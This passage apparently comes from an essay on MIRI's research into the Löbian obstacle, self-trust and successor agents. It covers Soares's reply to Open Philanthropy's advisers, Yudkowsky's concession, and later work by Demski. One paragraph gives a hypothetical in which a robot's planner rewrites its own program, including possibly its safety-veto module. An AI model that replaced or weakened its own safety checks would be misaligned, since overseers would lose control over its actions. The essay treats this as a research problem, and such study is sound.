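One internal reviewer had suggested two easier ways around the obstacle. An agent could have enough levels of the classical ladder for any finite number of successors, or it could improve its parts separately while each part kept some simple property. Soares granted that the ladder works "in a sense". But MIRI was treating the obstacle as a sign that something was missing from the theory of reasoning, and picking a large number would hide that sign, though MIRI did not rule out doing so for an actual machine. MIRI had also tried improving the parts separately and "quickly found that it doesn't help".

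A commenter under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* described a system of this kind. A robot arm bakes cakes in a box with a red button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that has a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The designers let the planner rewrite the program, subject to the same veto, and it proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. The module should easily approve this change, because both routines give the same output and it need not trust any new judgement. Replacing the safety module itself is harder. If the module can never be replaced, the system resembles a statistical Gödel machine with a fixed gate. If it can, the old module must decide whether to trust the new one's vetoes, which is the original problem again.

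Soares traced the remaining disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two questions. He thought that making a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than they expected. He also thought basic research had a better chance than they did of changing which kind of AI people build first. No theorem about self-trust can answer either question, so someone who agrees with the advisers on both can accept every result about logical inductors and still prefer to fund something else.

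Yudkowsky also conceded a point, in an email that Soares included with the reply. He expected the ideas that eventually help in a safe AI to have very simple cores, and he wrote that where MIRI's current solution to a problem looked mathematically hard, it was "a place where we're flailing around". He thought the main benefit of the work was stating problems clearly enough that others could see they were unsolved.

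By the time of Demski's 2023 post, the absence of a Löbian obstacle for probabilistic reasoners had become a starting point. In the 2025 paper *Understanding Trust*, he and his co-authors were still working out the conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would approve a successor like itself.
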